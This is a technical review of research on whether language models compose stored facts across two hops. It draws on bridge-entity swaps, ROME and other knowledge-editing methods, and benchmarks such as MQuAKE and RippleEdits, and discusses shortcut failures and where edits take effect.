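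If a model's second step is a one-way lookup, swapping the bridge entity should change the answers to questions that use stored facts in the direction the model learned. The swap should fail on questions that need those facts reversed. Suppose a model has seen the fact about Daphne Barrington only with her name first, and can answer both questions below before the edit.

| Question | Bridge after the swap | Predicted result |
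|---|---|---|
| Which film did Ann's best friend direct? | Daphne Barrington | The answer changes to "A Journey Through Time" |
| Who directed Ann's favourite film? | "A Journey Through Time" | The answer does not change to Daphne Barrington |

A failure on the second question would not be evidence against composition, because the model would also fail if the question named the film.

Reversed facts could also test whether an edit changes only what it is meant to change. If the model answers "Daphne Barrington" after the swap, but not when the question simply names the film, the edit probably inserted her name along with the film. This could happen if the researcher took the film's pattern from a sentence about its director, because the state at the film's title can contain information from earlier words.

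Good evidence supports the forward half of the prediction. Swapping France for China changed Claude's answers to four kinds of question. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (2026) also describes an experiment in which Wang and Xu copied a subject's representation from one prompt to another. This had largely the same effect as changing the subject in the text, even when the two prompts asked about different relations.

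Nobody appears to have tested the reverse half by swapping a bridge entity. The closest evidence is *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023), in which Xu, Ma and colleagues changed facts stored in a model's weights. For example, they made Paris the capital of England, then asked for the capital of England. With one leading method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave the new answer 98.45% of the time in the edited direction but only 0.88% in reverse. When they put the new fact in the prompt instead, the reverse figure was 51.78%.

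The test is demanding because Xu and colleagues included only cases where the model could already produce the old reverse fact, such as that England's capital is London. The new answer therefore had to overtake a strong existing one. But that can't fully explain the failures, because most editing methods did not even make the new answer more probable.

These results support the prediction only indirectly. Xu and colleagues changed a stored fact, whereas swapping a bridge leaves every fact in place and changes which one the model looks up. The models that Kim and colleagues trained would allow a more direct test. If the same swap worked on reversed questions in a model without the curse but failed in a model with it, that would show that an edit's result depends on how the model stores its relations.

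## Editing a stored fact and watching what follows from it

Swapping a bridge entity affects one run and leaves the model's stored facts unchanged. Researchers can instead change a fact in the model's weights and then ask ordinary questions that depend on it. If the edit places Dallas in Florida, a model that composes should also name Tallahassee as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers don't have to find or insert anything in the hidden states when they ask the question, but they do have to be sure that the edit changed the fact itself.

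### Rewriting one association

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. They first used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle". They then restored the original state at one layer and position and measured how much that probability recovered.

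Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from MLPs in the middle layers.

ROME treats a matrix W in one of these MLPs as a memory that turns a key, which identifies the subject, into a value, which carries facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

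1. It averages the key over short texts ending in "Space Needle", which gives k*.
2. It searches for a value, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris" without much changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W so that k* now produces v*:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C describes how keys usually vary, and using it limits the edit's effect on other facts. The new W maps k* exactly to v*. After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time on a standard question-answering test. But the second step selects v* mainly for its effect on the model's output, so v* may not represent Paris in the form a second hop would use.

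### What one changed fact should change

Suppose a researcher edits a model's stored fact about which state Dallas is in, changing Texas to Florida. She then asks the model for the capital, flower and motto of the state containing Dallas. In each case below, the model answers "Florida" when she asks directly which state Dallas is in.

| How the model works and what the edit changed | Capital | Flower | Motto |
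|---|---|---|---|
| Composition, and the edit changed the fact | Tallahassee | Orange blossom | In God We Trust |
| Joint table | Austin | Bluebonnet | Friendship |
| Composition, but with a stronger shortcut for the capital | Austin | Orange blossom | In God We Trust |
| Composition, but the edit changed only the direct answer | Austin | Bluebonnet | Friendship |

Old answers after the edit are ambiguous. A model that looks up answers in a joint table keeps giving them because the edit doesn't change the table's entries, but so does the model in the last row, which composes and still uses Texas as the bridge. New answers are ambiguous too, because a model that only adds up associations would also give them if the edit replaced Dallas's Texan associations with Floridian ones.

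Editing the second fact, such as the capital of Texas, tests the third premise more directly, because a single edit should change the model's answers to the questions about every Texan city.

### MQuAKE and RippleEdits

*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a benchmark for this kind of test. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the UK prime minister, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. Each question chains two to four facts and comes in three wordings, and a model passes if it answers any of the three correctly. Models edited with the methods available at the time did very badly on these questions.

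*DeepEdit* (2024) reported that 998 of the benchmark's expected answers in the commonly used set of 3,000 cases became wrong when all the edits were applied at once, because an edit for one case changed a fact that another needed. In *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) counted 265 such cases when 1,000 were edited together and none when only one was edited. These conflicts therefore can't explain failures in experiments that edit one case at a time.

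Another error can affect those experiments. In 672 cases, all three wordings of the question left out part of the chain. One case should have asked for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but the questions asked only about Mohler's own religion. If a researcher edits the stored fact about Mohler's employer, the model can correctly keep its old answer and still fail the test. Zhong and colleagues rewrote the questions. The benchmark's creators also released a corrected version, which removed the conflicts between edits but not the incomplete questions.

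*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark with six criteria, two of which test composition. For example, after an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model is asked for the profession of Prince's sibling under one criterion, which makes the new fact the first hop. Under the other, it is asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. The first hop there leads from the label to Prince, and the new fact is the second. The remaining four criteria cover logical consequences, other names for the subject and facts that should stay the same.

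The researchers included only edits that worked on the direct question. Even so, after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 37.9% of the first kind of composition question and 37.7% of the second. With another method, MEND, the figures were 17.0% and 13.6%. Comparing methods this way is risky because each has its own set of successful edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a later test in which between 18 and 99 of 100 edits qualified, depending on the model and method.

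Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average across the benchmark. The model could therefore use many new facts from the prompt that it couldn't use after a ROME edit. But the prompt named the new bridge entity, so the model didn't have to recall it.

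### Old answers that survive

If joint lookup caused the failures, the models should have kept giving their old answers. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures after ROME edits in each of three models, they found the old answer in only 20.5 to 27%. In the rest, the model declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer. *CaKE* (2025) gives an example that changes Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom. The correct answer to a dependent question became London, but models edited with three other methods answered "Moscow", "Birmingham" and "not known".

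*Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where a model keeps its old answer after an edit. One example changes the host country of the next Olympics from Japan to France. The continent should then change from Asia to Europe, but a model that links the Games directly to Asia may still answer Asia.

The researchers applied three editing methods to LLaMA-2 7B and GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, using MQuAKE's 3,000 cases. After ROME edits, GPT-J answered all the single-fact questions correctly in about 60% of cases, but answered at least one wording of the multi-hop question correctly in only 8.9%. The researchers counted a shortcut failure when a model answered every single-fact question correctly after the edit but still gave the old multi-hop answer. This happened with at least one of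 the three wordings in 14.6 to 24.1% of cases, depending on the model and method. Incomplete questions like the one about Mohler may have inflated these figures.

The old answer persisted across all three wordings more often when the head entity and answer frequently appeared together in Wikipedia. Fanta and Atlanta, for example, appear together more than 25,000 times, so a model may retrieve Atlanta as the headquarters of Fanta's manufacturer without first identifying Coca-Cola. This pattern supports joint lookup. However, correct new answers were also more common among pairs that appeared together more than ten times. For LLaMA-2 with ROME, 17.7% of these cases had at least one correct answer, compared with 12.2% overall. Frequent pairs may simply involve facts that the model has learned better.

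Ju and colleagues then zeroed the neurons that contributed most to the multi-hop answers. For the same model, method and frequent pairs, shortcut failures fell from 32.1% to 25.4%, but the share of cases with a correct new answer rose only from 17.7% to 19.2%. If the model had a working way to compose the facts and shortcuts were overriding it, removing the shortcuts should have raised that share more. The rise may have been small because the removal was incomplete or because the new fact did not reach the second hop.

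### Did the edit change the fact or only the answer?

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* tests the second explanation. For example, a model is fine-tuned on the fact that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then asked to name the head of state of that person's country. Three models recalled the fine-tuned facts 97 to 100% of the time when asked directly. But Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered only 30% of 213 questions that required combining a new fact with one it already knew. It had answered 54% of the same chains correctly with its original facts.

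The model's hidden states suggest that this happened because fine-tuning taught it to say "Japan" without reliably making Japan the bridge. At the layer where the second hop finishes using the bridge, the state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before the edit. Across the models and two training methods, in 25 to 56% of the errors the model gave the bridge as the answer, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state.

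When the researcher replaced the bridge's state with the original model's state for the new entity, Qwen2.5's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Many of the failures therefore came from the wrong bridge rather than a missing second step. Ju and colleagues would have counted the old answer from such a model as a shortcut failure, even though the model may have composed it from the old fact.

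The researcher took the replacement state from a sentence such as "This is about Japan", so the state may also have contained Japan's attributes. The result therefore shows that the model can use the new bridge, but not whether it does so through a shared second step.

A model can still fail when the new bridge entity can be read from its internal state. With fine-tuning and two related methods, the models answered 36 to 45% of questions correctly when the state resembled the new entity in most of the relevant layers, and 14 to 24% otherwise. If the model knows the second fact, a pre-edit answer is better evidence of a shortcut in the first group than in the second.

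### Editing along the two-hop route

Some newer methods are meant to change a fact everywhere the model uses it. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* finds that models recall facts about an entity from deeper MLP layers when the question doesn't name that entity. Edits that use only direct questions mainly change the shallower layers. The finding is consistent with results from the small models that Wang, Yue and colleagues trained, which stored a second copy of many facts in their upper layers.

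*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tested GPT-J on 240 questions in which the edited fact was the first hop and 359 in which it was the second. Making redundant edits raised two-hop accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. *ACE* (2025) traces the computation at the level of neurons, where "query" neurons activate "value" neurons at each step. The unstated entity can itself act as a query.

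AlphaEdit's results can depend heavily on the position of the edited fact. The method writes new facts into early layers at the subject's name. In the tests reported in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, it scored 46 to 53% on the 213 questions, but only 2 to 12% when the subject of the edited fact was an unstated bridge. After such an edit, a model might give Waco as the capital of Texas but still give Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas.

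This failure is consistent with the premise that the questions share a second step, because questions about all Texan cities could still use the same deeper copy of the fact. To test this, a researcher could edit the deeper copy using a question about Dallas, then ask the model about Houston without further training.

*CaKE* instead trains the model on practice questions that use the new fact in a chain. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning and with the method that writes the bridge as the model normally represents it, all on Qwen2.5 7B.

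| Method | Standard MQuAKE questions | Questions where a new fact leads to a known one |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 71% | 30% |
| CaKE | 75% | 27% |
| Writing the bridge as the model reads it | 83% | 71% |

Of the 300 standard questions, 241 ended in the newly written fact, so the correct answer was a word the edit had just trained the model to produce. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence of composition. For the questions in the second column, the answer was never the new object, and CaKE's practice questions gave no advantage.

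### Where an edit works and where the fact is

These results do not necessarily mean that a fact is stored in the layer where editing it works best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. For each fact, they compared the causal tracing effect at a layer with how much a ROME edit there raised the probability of the new answer.

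At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last.

Edits succeeded so often that there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues used other editing methods and measures of success, and when they tried to erase or strengthen existing facts. In these tests, it explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

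An edit at one layer may be able to override information that the model gathers at others, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored at that layer. This doesn't show that causal tracing is wrong, because tracing is used to find which states carry the information, while editing tests where a change can alter the output.

The same caution applies to edits in deeper layers that change two-hop answers, since they may override an answer without correcting the fact behind it. Checking several dependent answers helps distinguish these cases. An override that only promotes "Tallahassee" wouldn't also change the flower and motto to Florida's, and one that only promotes "Florida" on the direct question would leave the old capital, flower and motto in place.
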